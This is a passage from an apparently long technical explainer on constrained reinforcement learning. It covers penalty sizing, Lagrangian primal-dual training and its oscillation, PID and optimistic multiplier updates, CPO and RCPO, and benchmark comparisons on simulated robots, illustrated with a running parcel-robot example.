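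Jiang and colleagues use a finite penalty, which is zero while the agent's total cost D stays within the limit c. When D first exceeds c, the agent receives a penalty of λ times the total so far, and then λ times each further cost. They adjust these penalties to cancel discounting, so breaking the limit lowers an episode's return by exactly λD.

A short argument shows how large λ has to be if at most a fraction α of episodes may exceed the limit:

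1. Let Ψ* be the best return without any constraint and Ψ̄ the best return of a policy that never exceeds the limit. The second policy pays no penalty, so the best penalised return is at least Ψ̄.
2. Before penalties, the agent cannot earn more than Ψ*. The best penalised policy therefore pays at most Ψ* − Ψ̄ in penalties on average.
3. Each episode over the limit costs the agent more than λc, so the fraction of such episodes is at most (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/(λc).

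Setting λ to (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/(αc) is therefore enough. For example, if Ψ* is 10, Ψ̄ is 9, the limit c is 10 units and α is 5%, λ should be at least 2.

Jiang and colleagues give a similar bound, (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/φ, for a limit on the average cost. φ is the limit minus the largest average contribution that episodes within the limit can make. If some policy can use exactly the permitted amount in every episode, φ is zero and the bound gives no finite penalty. Both results guarantee only that the policy meets the requirement, so it may be far more cautious than necessary and lose task return.

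They show that, with slightly different penalties, the policy is also optimal for a constraint on probability or average excess. However, the limit for which it is optimal depends on λ, so a designer who wants a particular limit still has to search for the right penalty. Their training procedure starts with a chosen λ and multiplies it by 0.95 whenever recent episodes have all stayed within the limit, down to a set minimum.

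Recording the cost doesn't by itself make a requirement strict. Yu and colleagues consider tasks that never end, with a limit on the long-run average. A variable z rises when the agent violates the requirement and falls when the agent does better than required, so an early surplus can still offset later violations. At each step the agent receives the task reward plus Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where z′ is the next value of z. Φ is zero when z is negative. For positive z, it grows quadratically at first and then linearly.

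The added terms telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so the total over T steps is the task reward minus Φ of the final z. Grześ warned that such an end term can change the best policy, but here the designer wants that change because the term penalises accumulated violation. Because Φ has a limited slope, the penalty on any one step is also bounded, unlike the infinite penalty in Sauté RL.

Yu and colleagues prove that the reward lost and the total violation both grow roughly with the square root of T, so their averages per step tend to zero. Their algorithm needs a finite set of states and a known margin by which some policy can exceed the requirement. Tracking z also takes a lot of computation, because for a run of 10,000 steps their grid has about four million values of z for each original state.

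### Sizing a penalty for unsafe endings

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, offer a formula for tasks without discounting in which some ways of ending an episode are unsafe. A safe policy, in their definition, is one that makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. They propose that the reward for an unsafe ending should be just below

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. D is the *diameter*, the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all states and all policies that are sure to end it. C is the *controllability*. Any two policies have a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.

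An unsafe policy can gain at most about (R_max − R_min) × D in ordinary rewards, but its chance of ending unsafely is higher by at least C in some state. Dividing the maximum gain by C therefore gives a penalty large enough to outweigh it. C is 1 in a deterministic task and shrinks as randomness increases, so the penalty grows.

For example, a parcel robot might have an undiscounted task whose state records inspections. Inspecting a parcel gives a reward of −1, and delivering an inspected parcel gives 10. The longest route to an ending takes two steps and C is 1, so the formula gives a reward of (−1 − 10) × 2 = −22 for delivering an uninspected parcel. Inspecting first returns 9 in total, so any reward below 9 for an uninspected delivery would have been enough. The formula gives a larger penalty than this task needs because it covers every task with rewards in the same range.

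*ROSARL* also claims that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all reward functions. This can't be right, since a task whose best policy is already safe needs no penalty.

Because D and C are hard to measure, Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training from the difference between the agent's lowest and highest value estimates, which amounts to assuming that C is 1. They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards, where any collision ended the episode. Over ten runs, it failed much less often than two constrained methods with a cost limit of zero, but its returns were also lower. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe its policies as very risk-averse. The method applies only when an unsafe state ends the episode.

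### What do very large penalties do to learning?

In theory, an exact penalty can be as large as the designer likes, but in practice large penalties slow training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties between 0 and 5 in a grid world with lava. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. According to *CSPO*, large coefficients can also make gradient estimates noisier and policies too conservative.

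In the parcel robot example, the noise comes from rare failures that carry a large penalty. Suppose the robot inspects 99% of its parcels once and delivers the rest uninspected. With P = 2, its return is 9 for an inspected parcel and 8 for an uninspected one, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. With P = 1,000, the return for an uninspected parcel is −990 and the standard deviation is about 99. The learning algorithm would then need nearly 10,000 episodes to estimate the average return to within about 1, roughly the difference between inspecting once and inspecting twice.

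A large penalty P can also stop a half-trained agent from attempting the task. A robot that delivers every parcel but inspects only half of them averages a return of 9.5 − P/2. If P is above 19, this is below zero, and the robot would do better never to deliver. An agent that settles early on never delivering may not discover that inspecting every parcel returns 9.

Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, although designers often can't calculate it.

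### What breaks the guarantees?

All these results concern the requirement as the designer stated it. If the threshold is too high, the penalty faithfully preserves the wrong policy. Requiring B ≥ 1.9 makes the parcel robot inspect twice and lowers its task return to 8.1. A limit that is too strict can also exclude a best task policy that was perfectly acceptable. (A cost that measures the wrong thing causes similar trouble.)

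Sometimes no policy meets every requirement. Suppose the parcel robot must inspect every parcel but also deliver it on the first step. It receives a penalty of P for delivering a parcel uninspected and Q for still holding the parcel one step later. Delivering at once returns 10 − P and inspecting first returns 9 − 0.9Q, so the robot inspects only if P is above 1 + 0.9Q. The two penalties now set a trade-off between the requirements, which the designer wanted to avoid.

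Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, handle such conflicts by ranking the requirements. An agent gains nothing by exceeding a threshold, and a less important requirement matters only when choosing between policies that do equally well on the more important ones. If inspection comes first, the parcel robot inspects regardless of P and Q. One way to find a policy that respects the ranking is to solve a series of constrained problems, adding requirements in order of importance until no policy can meet them all. Tercan and Prabhu warn that the versions of Q-learning designed for ranked requirements lack Q-learning's usual guarantee of convergence.

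A designer can also state a requirement relative to what is possible, such as taking at most 20% longer than the fastest route. Some policy can always meet such a requirement, whereas a fixed limit of 30 minutes may be impossible to meet.

If chance can make any policy fail, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties on failure to harm task performance. A very large penalty would make the agent give up almost any amount of reward for a slightly lower chance of failure. They suggest setting a limit on the risk instead.

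An exact penalty can still work when a restricted set of policies invalidates the duality argument. In the earlier example of the robot with three fixed routines, no bonus made the quick inspection best. If the robot instead loses P for falling one inspection short, no inspection returns 10 − P, the quick inspection 6 and the thorough one 4, so the quick inspection is best for any P above 4. The cosine example from Ramirez and colleagues behaves the same way. At ε = 0.5, a penalty on the excess recovers the solution if its weight is above about 1.73, three times the multiplier suggested by the slopes of the curves there.

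In general, the penalty P must exceed the task return gained per unit of violation for every policy that breaks the requirement. A finite set of policies always has a largest such ratio, but an infinite set may not. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is always enough for neural-network controllers. Changing a network's behaviour in unsafe states may also change its behaviour in safe ones.

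Finally, training rarely finds the exact maximum. If a policy's penalised return is within ε of the best, the inequality for exact penalties limits its violation to

v(π) ≤ ε/(P − λ*)

With P = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, the parcel robot's shortfall can be as large as 1, meaning it makes no inspections. With P = 11 and the same ε, the shortfall is at most 0.05. This is a reason not to choose a penalty barely above λ*, although ε may grow if a larger penalty makes training harder. Pandit and colleagues leave a margin by capping the weight at 2/δ. The multiplier is at most 1/δ in their setting, because losses lie between 0 and 1 and some policy stays δ below the budget.

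## How do algorithms find the constrained policy?

A designer who uses a violation penalty has to make it larger than λ*, the optimal Lagrange multiplier, usually without knowing its value. Most algorithms for constrained problems avoid this guess by adjusting the multiplier during training.

### The primal-dual loop

Optimisation theorists call the policy the primal variable and the multiplier the dual variable, so a method that updates both is *primal-dual*. It repeats three steps:

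1. Improve the policy on the weighted reward, which is the task reward plus λ times the constrained signal.
2. Run the policy for some episodes and measure B, the expected total of that signal.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(d − B)), where d is the required level and η is a step size.

The maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, because a negative multiplier would punish the agent for the behaviour the designer wants. For a cost with an upper limit, the bracket becomes the cost minus the limit. The rule is gradient descent on D(λ), the upper bound in the dual problem, because the slope of D at λ is B − d for the best policy at that λ.

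The parcel robot has to reach an inspection return of 1. Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at 0, and step 1 always finds the best policy for the current λ. As before, the robot delivers at once if λ is below 1 and inspects forever if λ is above 1. When λ equals 1, the two policies tie, and we let the robot deliver.

| Update | λ before the update | Policy | B | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 0, 0.1, …, 1.0 | Deliver at once | 0 | Rises by 0.1 each time, to 1.1 |
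| 12 | 1.1 | Inspect forever | 10 | 0.2 |
| 13 to 21 | 0.2, 0.3, …, 1.0 | Deliver at once | 0 | Rises by 0.1 each time, to 1.1 |
| 22 | 1.1 | Inspect forever | 10 | 0.2 |

From update 13 on, the run repeats a cycle in which nine policies deliver immediately and one inspects forever. Over a cycle, B averages 1 and the task return averages 9, the same values as the intended optimum. But no policy in the run inspects once and then delivers. If the designer stops training at a random point in the cycle, there is a 90% chance that the robot never inspects and a 10% chance that it never delivers.

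The multiplier λ ends each cycle where it began, so its rises and falls cancel, which is possible only if B averages d over the cycle. More generally, if λ starts at 0, the average shortfall after K updates is at most λ/(ηK), where λ is the latest value. This bound shrinks to zero as K grows, as long as λ stays bounded.

A large step size causes the opposite error, making the robot inspect too much on average. With η = 0.5, λ goes from 0 to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the robot then inspects forever. The next update would take λ to −3, but the rule stops it at 0. This discards most of the fall, so the robot needs only three deliveries before it inspects forever again. B now averages 2.5, which meets the requirement, and the task return averages 7.5. For this robot, any step size up to 1/9 avoids the problem.

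The robot keeps switching between extremes even when η is smaller. With η = 0.01, λ moves only between 0.92 and 1.01, but each cycle still contains nine immediate deliveries and one endless inspection.

### The average policy and the last policy

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of convergence. In *average-iterate* convergence, the average over all updates approaches the solution, and in *last-iterate* convergence, the latest policy does. Results from game theory guarantee average-iterate convergence for primal-dual training on occupancy measures with suitable updates, including ordinary gradient steps. They do not guarantee last-iterate convergence, although developers normally keep the last policy.

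The difference appears in an experiment with a simulated walker that has to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curves look smooth when averaged over several training runs, but a single run swings between walking normally, which exceeds the limit, and lying on the ground. Published results usually show averaged curves, which can hide this problem.

Choosing at random among the saved policies, or adjusting the multipliers after training as described earlier, uses the average itself. Combining the policies into a single averaged policy is harder. In the parcel robot's cycle, averaging the action probabilities would make the robot inspect with probability 0.1 at every step, for an inspection return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.11, far below the required 1. Averaging the occupancy measures gives the right inspection probability, 10/19 (about 0.53), but a neural network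 does not store its occupancy measure. Moskovitz and colleagues tried averaging the network's parameters in a small problem with two states, and this did not converge either.

The swings are mildest when the limit is close to the lowest or highest value the agent can reach, because one signal then dominates the weighted reward. Moskovitz and colleagues found that an earlier paper used limits near these extremes on the Real-World RL Suite, a common set of test tasks, to avoid oscillation. Good results on those tasks are therefore weak evidence that a method works with limits in between.

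### Damping the oscillation

Practical algorithms improve the policy a little at a time instead of finding the best one for each λ, but this alone does not stop the cycling. The parcel robot's Lagrangian can be written as

9 + (λ − 1)(B − 1)

Suppose each update changes B by 0.1(λ − 1) and λ by −0.1(B − 1). While λ is above 1, B rises. Once B passes 1, λ starts to fall, but B keeps rising until λ is back to 1. By then the robot is inspecting far too much, so λ keeps falling below 1. B and λ circle the solution, where both equal 1.

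The table shows how quickly the distance from the solution changes under several update rules. The starting point is close enough to the solution that neither B nor λ reaches a limit.

| Rule | Order of updates | Long-run change in distance per update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | Both at once | Grows by 0.5% |
| Plain gradient steps | In turn | None |
| Optimistic steps | Both at once | Shrinks by 0.5% |
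| Proportional term added to λ | In turn | Shrinks by 5% |

The last row uses an idea from control engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual multiplier is an *integral* controller, since it adds up all past violations. Such a controller keeps pushing after the violation has gone, because the sum takes time to run down. They add two terms, which gives a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule:

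λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of Δ, which the algorithm keeps at zero or above, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. The proportional term drops as soon as the violation shrinks, which helps keep the agent from overshooting. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is climbing, even if it is still below the limit. The integral term is needed because the other two vanish once the cost settles at its limit, and without it the agent would have no incentive to keep the cost there.

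Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from 2019 in which robots reach goals or press buttons on a floor with randomly placed hazards. Every contact with a hazard adds to the cost. The robots range from a simple point to the four-legged, 12-joint Doggo. The ordinary multiplier caused oscillation or overshoot in most of these tasks. Raising K_I made the swings smaller and eventually removed them, but reduced returns, because the multiplier jumped between extremes and left the agent little time to learn the task. Adding a proportional term kept returns high with fewer violations over a wide range of K_I. In one of the Doggo tasks, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

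ReLOAD instead uses *optimistic* updates, which double the current gradient and subtract the previous one to extrapolate the next gradient. In the parcel robot example, this bends the circular path inwards. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the solution when the algorithm works directly on occupancy measures with a step size below 1/2. Policies still tie at the best multipliers, but the algorithm reaches the tied policy that also satisfies the constraint because the policy and multipliers converge together.

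They also prove that optimistic updates for the multiplier alone are not always enough. This is compatible with the success of PID control, which also changes only the multiplier, because an optimistic multiplier update is the special case of a PID rule with K_D = 0 and K_P equal to K_I. Stooke and colleagues could choose K_P freely, and in one of the Doggo tests it was 100 times K_I.

The guarantee for ReLOAD does not cover neural networks, so the evidence for them is experimental. Moskovitz and colleagues collected five simulated control tasks in which standard agents oscillate. They compared ReLOAD with ordinary multipliers, PID control and a fixed weight equal to the average final multiplier of earlier runs. ReLOAD scored highest on every task, where the score was the task reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. The walker trained with ReLOAD learned to move forward on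 its knees. The agent with the fixed weight did worse, as expected from the earlier argument about ties, although its weight was only an estimate.

By 2026, researchers had connected these methods to the older *augmented Lagrangian* method, which adds a squared violation penalty to the Lagrangian. Ramirez and colleagues cite a proof that the two are equivalent when the multiplier has proportional and integral terms. With enough damping, training can converge to a well-behaved solution if it starts close enough to it. In Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example, the multiplier updates do not converge without damping.

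### Lagrangian PPO, SAC and RCPO

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can carry out step 1 of the loop. Two popular choices are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which also rewards randomness in the agent's actions. PPO learns from new episodes, which also provide an estimate of the current policy's cost. SAC reuses experience from earlier policies, so updating the multiplier requires recent episodes or a separate estimate of that cost.

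Stooke and colleagues built their method on PPO. They trained one network to predict task returns and another to predict costs, because a single prediction of the weighted total would be out of date whenever λ changed. They also divided the whole objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ did not make the policy update too large.

An earlier algorithm, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), does use a single prediction. Its *critic* is a network that predicts the weighted return r − λc, where r is the task reward, c the cost and λ the multiplier. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. RCPO updates the multiplier using the constraint as the designer stated it, which may limit an average over an episode or a probability. The critic cannot learn such quantities step by step, so it uses a discounted sum of costs instead.

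Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability one to a policy that satisfies the constraint. Their main assumption is that an agent that only reduced the discounted cost would always end up with a feasible policy. For a robot with a limit on average motor force, applying no force would be such a policy. They do not prove that the final policy has the highest task return among the feasible ones. The standard theory behind the proof also requires the best policy to change smoothly with λ. The parcel robot's best policy jumps from delivering to inspecting at λ = 1, so updating the multiplier slowly does not stop it from cycling.

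In the main experiment, six simulated robots had to move forward while keeping their average torque (the turning force at their joints) below 25%. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table shows RCPO beside the fixed weight that earned the highest reward while meeting the limit.

| Robot | RCPO: torque | RCPO: reward | Fixed weight: torque | Fixed weight: reward |
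|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24% | 73 | 2.4% | 12 |
| Walker | 25.2% | 592 | 24.6% | 3,364 |
| Hopper | 26% | 1,139 | 15.7% | 866 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606 | None met the limit | – |
| Half-cheetah | 26.7% | 1,547 | 13.9% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,032 | 16.6% | 1,012 |

RCPO came close to the limit on five robots but slightly exceeded it on three. It clearly failed on the walker, where it lost over 80% of the reward. The best fixed weight for the walker was zero, so ordinary training already met the limit. The results show that one weight does not suit every robot, but the second and third fixed weights differed by a factor of 10,000, and a finer search might have found good weights for some robots.

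### Trust regions and projections

Primal-dual training allows many violations before the multiplier is large enough. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to satisfy the constraint approximately. Their algorithm, CPO, solves a small constrained problem at each update. It maximises the estimated gain in task return, subject to two conditions:

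- the current cost plus the estimated change in cost is at most the limit
- the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, is at most δ

The second condition defines a *trust region*, within which estimates from the old policy's data should still be accurate. CPO replaces the returns with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, then solves for the multipliers from scratch at each update, so past violations can't build up in them. If the proposed policy fails the conditions on the sampled data, CPO shortens the step. When no policy in the trust region can meet the limit, CPO uses that update only to reduce the cost.

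Suppose the parcel robot's state does not record inspections and the robot starts with B = 5. With accurate estimates, CPO would reduce the robot's inspections until B reached 1 and then stop, since any further reduction would break the requirement. The robot would not cycle, but it would still deliver many parcels uninspected because it would meet the requirement only on average.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an exact update is at most

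d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, meaning how much more its next action costs than the old policy's would. The bound is loose for far-sighted agents. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. The practical algorithm adds its own approximation errors, so the researchers also built in a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

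"Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its algorithm, CPO, on simulated robots that run in a circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit throughout training. A primal-dual method with the same kind of policy update usually met the limit by the end of training but violated it earlier. On one task, this method kept a four-legged robot near the limit until the robot learned to run, at around update 350. The cost then rose faster than the method could raise the multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce returns.

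Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties on the running robot. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot ignored the safe zone, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

A later algorithm, introduced in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), first improves the task return in each update and then moves the policy to the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. Nearness is measured by KL divergence or by distance between network parameters. Each update is guaranteed to have a solution, unlike in CPO. The paper reports results that match or exceed those of earlier methods, and finds that the better distance measure depends on the task.

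### Barriers and exact penalties

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), from 2019, avoids multiplier updates by adding a logarithmic barrier to the PPO objective. The barrier shifts the solution, just as the parcel robot's barrier made it inspect slightly too much. Stooke and colleagues note that IPO's policies are theoretically suboptimal, that the designer has to tune the barrier's strength, and that the method normally needs a feasible initial policy. A randomly initialised network may not be feasible, and noisy cost estimates can make a feasible policy appear to violate the constraint.

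P3O, the algorithm in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtracts the estimated violation, multiplied by a fixed weight κ, from the PPO objective. Its guarantee is the exactness result from the previous section, which requires κ to be above λ*. In the parcel robot example, suppose each policy update changes B by 0.1 times the slope of the penalised return. The slope is −1 when B is above 1, so B falls by 0.1 per update. Below 1, the slope is κ − 1. With κ = 1.5, B then rises by 0.05 per update and stays within 0.1 of the requirement. With κ = 11, B rises by a whole inspection whenever it falls below 1, then takes about ten updates to come back down, and averages about 1.45. Both penalties have the same best policy, but training with the larger one stays further from it unless the updates become smaller.

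### How do the algorithms compare?

Stooke and colleagues report that basic Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in the 2019 comparison that introduced Safety Gym, a shared benchmark. Achiam and colleagues had reported different results on other tasks two years earlier. Stooke and colleagues then found in their own experiments that PID control improved on the basic methods.

*Saute RL* (2022), the paper on adding the remaining safety budget to the agent's state, did not reproduce that improvement. It found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. These are its results during training on a Safety Gym task in which a car drives to a goal.

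| Method | Task score | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 |
| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 |
| Safety budget in the state | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first three constrained methods hardly changed the worst tenth of episodes. Adding the budget to the state almost eliminated the cost and lowered the task score by only 5%. The comparison is uneven because that method aims to satisfy the limit in every episode, while the others limit an average. For a designer who cares about individual episodes, the result suggests that whether the limit applies to every episode or to an average can matter more than which multiplier rule is used.

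The policy update used with the multiplier can also affect task reward. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) ran RCPO on Safety Gym with three different policy updates, setting the limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. All three reached the limit at about the same rate, but the paper's new update collected more task reward than PPO or the trust-region method TRPO. A low return in a constrained run may therefore come from the policy update rather than the constraint.

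These papers date from 2017 to 2023, and almost all of them introduce an algorithm and report that it did well. They agree that the basic loop often oscillates, but they don't reliably rank the remedies.

### Is a step size easier to choose than a weight?

With a primal-dual method, the designer chooses a step size instead of a weight. This is an improvement if the result depends less on the step size than it did on the weight. For the parcel robot, every step size up to 1/9 gives an average inspection return of exactly 1, which no fixed weight reliably achieves.

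The classification test by Ramirez and colleagues, described earlier, showed the same pattern, with 15 of 20 numbers working as step sizes and none as fixed weights. The five step sizes that failed were the smallest, and they made the multiplier grow too slowly to reach the necessary value before training ended. More training can therefore help with a poor step size, but it can't correct a poor weight, because the weight defines a different problem from the intended one. If the multiplier never stops growing, the constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

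In two earlier studies on images, however, a squared penalty on constraint violations gave better results than Lagrangian training and took less computation. *Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) describes both. One study was on image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, and the constraints limited the size of a region. The other estimated a person's three-dimensional pose, with constraints such as equal arm lengths.

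Some of the reasons lie in how those Lagrangian methods worked. A textbook version would retrain the network after every change in the multipliers, which is impractical, so the researchers used approximations. The pose method enforced only a random subset of the constraints at each step, and Kervadec and colleagues suggest that it may have broken constraints it had just satisfied. Segmentation can also need a separate multiplier for each constraint on each image. A multiplier can stay positive after its constraint is satisfied, so training keeps enforcing the constraint for no benefit.

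Squared penalties have a similar weakness when constraints compete. A satisfied constraint adds nothing to the penalty, so an update that fixes one constraint can break another, and training may alternate between violating the two. Kervadec and colleagues propose a logarithmic barrier that is also defined where a constraint is violated. Its penalty rises as the network approaches the limit, and unlike an ordinary barrier, it allows training to start from a network that violates the constraints. In segmentation experiments, they report better accuracy, constraint satisfaction and stability than with existing methods, especially with many constraints.

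Since then, Lagrangian training has become more practical. Developers usually adjust the multipliers after each small update of the network instead of retraining it for every adjustment, and software libraries handle the bookkeeping. PID control and the augmented Lagrangian method address the oscillation. Ramirez and colleagues list large-scale uses such as shrinking image classifiers and enforcing fairness across 100 groups of people.

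The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. The penalties that did better in the image studies were violation penalties, which Ramirez and colleagues exempt from their criticism and did not test. Their experiment therefore does not show that multipliers would beat a squared penalty. They also acknowledge that when a program measures a constraint on small batches of data, the noisy estimates keep the multiplier fluctuating, and that damping the fluctuations adds another number to tune.

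## What have direct comparisons in control and robotics found?

Theory describes the best policy under a given weight or constraint, but a designer also needs to know whether constraints or auxiliary rewards are more likely to produce a good agent in a reasonable number of training runs. Several studies have compared the two approaches on simulated and real robots, although they often gave them different amounts of training or different information.

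### How hard is it to find good weights?

Roy and colleagues measured how quickly the search for weights becomes impractical as the number of requirements grows. In their navigation task, designed with video-game characters in mind, an agent has to cross an arena to a goal. It must meet the limits mentioned earlier for looking at a marker and keeping off forbidden ground (here lava), and it must also have energy left 99% of the time. The agent earns a small reward for progress and another for arriving. For each requirement it breaks on a step, it loses a fixed amount of reward, which is that requirement's weight.

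For each weight, the researchers tried seven values between 0.1 and 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination.

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met every requirement and navigated well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, so the agent met that requirement at all seven weights and still navigated well at many of them. Avoiding lava interferes much more. With both requirements, most of the 49 agents either broke a limit or navigated badly. The two successful pairs of weights were (0.1, 2) and (0.25, 1).

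The searches show that good combinations of weights become rare, but some may still exist. Seven values per weight, spread over a hundredfold range, leave wide gaps, and an engineer with some experience would not try all 343 combinations. Each agent also trained for only 3 million steps, whereas the later agents with five constraints trained for 10 million, so some of the 343 failures may come from short training rather than bad weights. However, the whole search took about a billion steps, roughly a hundred times as many as one of the longer constrained runs.

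### Obeying every limit and failing the task

The constrained agents used SAC with the primal-dual loop described earlier. Roy and colleagues made three changes to the usual method.

The first was to use only indicator signals as costs, so the designer can state every limit as a rate. The program measures each rate by averaging the indicator over a batch of recorded steps. A designer who wants the opposite behaviour replaces the indicator I with 1 − I. This doesn't turn a penalty into a bonus, so it gives the agent no new reason to prolong its episodes.

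They also normalised the multipliers. If an agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a constraint, an ordinary multiplier keeps growing and eventually causes huge, unstable updates. In the normalised version, each constraint has a number z that rises while the agent violates it, and the weights are

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

where a₀ is a constant. The task reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀ = 1 − Σλₖ, so all the weights add up to one. To test this, the researchers set an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. With normalised multipliers, training stayed stable.

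These two changes were enough when the researchers imposed the constraints one at a time. With all five at once, the agent learned to obey the constraints but failed to navigate to the goal. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that was difficult to leave without breaking one of them.

Normalisation can contribute to this. If a₀ is 0 and there are five constraints, the task reward has a weight of 1/6 when every z is 0. If every z rises to 3, that weight drops to about 1%, so the agent has almost no incentive to attempt the task while it is still looking for a feasible policy.

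The third change addressed this problem by adding a constraint that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then learned to navigate while meeting all five behaviour limits. Training was faster when the weight on the ordinary task reward was set to the larger of λ₀ and the success constraint's multiplier. Roy and colleagues call this a *bootstrap constraint*. In the example above, adding a success constraint whose z is also 3 raises the weight on the task reward from about 1% to about 17%. The task reward also gives the agent feedback on its progress towards the goal, which a bare success signal does not.

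If the best feasible policy already succeeds 99% of the time, the success constraint does not change which policy is best. The original five-constraint problem therefore described what the designer wanted reasonably well, and the failure came from training. The repaired method also worked on a larger map with buildings and uneven ground, where an agent met four constraints within 50 million steps.

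The same failure appears on Safety Gym, a standard benchmark. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained PPO with Lagrange multipliers on 12 Safety Gym tasks and compared it with unconstrained PPO. In five of the tasks, the constrained agent earned less than 3% of the unconstrained return. Its violations fell to between 1% and 12% of the unconstrained level, but an agent that hardly attempts its task has few chances to hit a hazard.

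Quint and colleagues then gave the agent an extra input, a simple record of how close it was to a violation. This raised the return from 2% to 20% of the unconstrained level in one of the five tasks and from 3% to 26% in another, but the return in the other three stayed at about 3% or below. Readers can therefore learn little about a constrained agent from a low violation count unless the researchers also report how well it does its task.

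### Teaching the task first

Auxiliary rewards with fixed weights can prevent an agent from learning its task in much the same way. If a robot arm loses reward for every large or abrupt movement, it may learn to keep still before it discovers how to pick anything up. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tackled this by changing when the auxiliary reward starts, without using a constraint. Their reward is

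(1 − w) × task reward + w × auxiliary reward

Training starts with w = 0. When the task reward stops improving, the program gradually raises w to a target the designer chose. It stores the two rewards separately for each past step, so it can recalculate the total and reuse old experience as w changes.

The researchers compared this two-stage curriculum with training on the final weights from the start, using both SAC and the related algorithm TD3. They did three training runs per setting on simulated arms, a simulated mobile robot and a set of standard control tasks. The curriculum raised average success from 62.1% to 97.6% on four arm tasks with w = 0.25, and from 52.4% to 65.8% on the mobile robot, averaged over three target weights. The timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough for the agent to learn the task.

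The curriculum didn't remove the need for a suitable weight. At w = 0.75 on the arm tasks, agents had success rates near zero both with and without it. Raising w from 0.25 to 0.75 makes the auxiliary reward nine times as large relative to the task reward. Starting from a different policy cannot change which policy is best under the final weights, so a parcel robot with a bonus of 1.5 per inspection would still earn the most reward by inspecting forever, even if it had first learned to deliver.

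In the mobile robot experiments, for example, the researchers normally kept the reward for reaching the goal at full size throughout training. When they let w shrink it along with the rest of the task reward, the SAC agent did better in the second stage by collecting auxiliary rewards and neglecting the goal.

Freitag and colleagues argue that constraints are a poor fit for many behaviours because energy use and smoothness have no natural threshold. This is a good reason to prefer a weight when the designer wants a continuing trade-off. But they did not test a constrained agent, so their results show only that the curriculum beats a fixed weighted sum applied from the start. The results also leave open whether a constrained agent would benefit from learning the task first. Roy and colleagues' bootstrap constraint suggests that it might, since it also gives the task more weight early in training.

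### Can constraints replace the task reward?

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and set the task reward to zero. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and has to stand up from an arbitrary pose without damaging itself. The researchers described the whole job as constraints:

- every hip angle and knee position ends within 0.001 radians or 0.001 metres of its target
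- the robot does not fall
- its body does not touch the floor
- its hip joints turn no faster than 2 radians per second
- its body ends parallel to the floor

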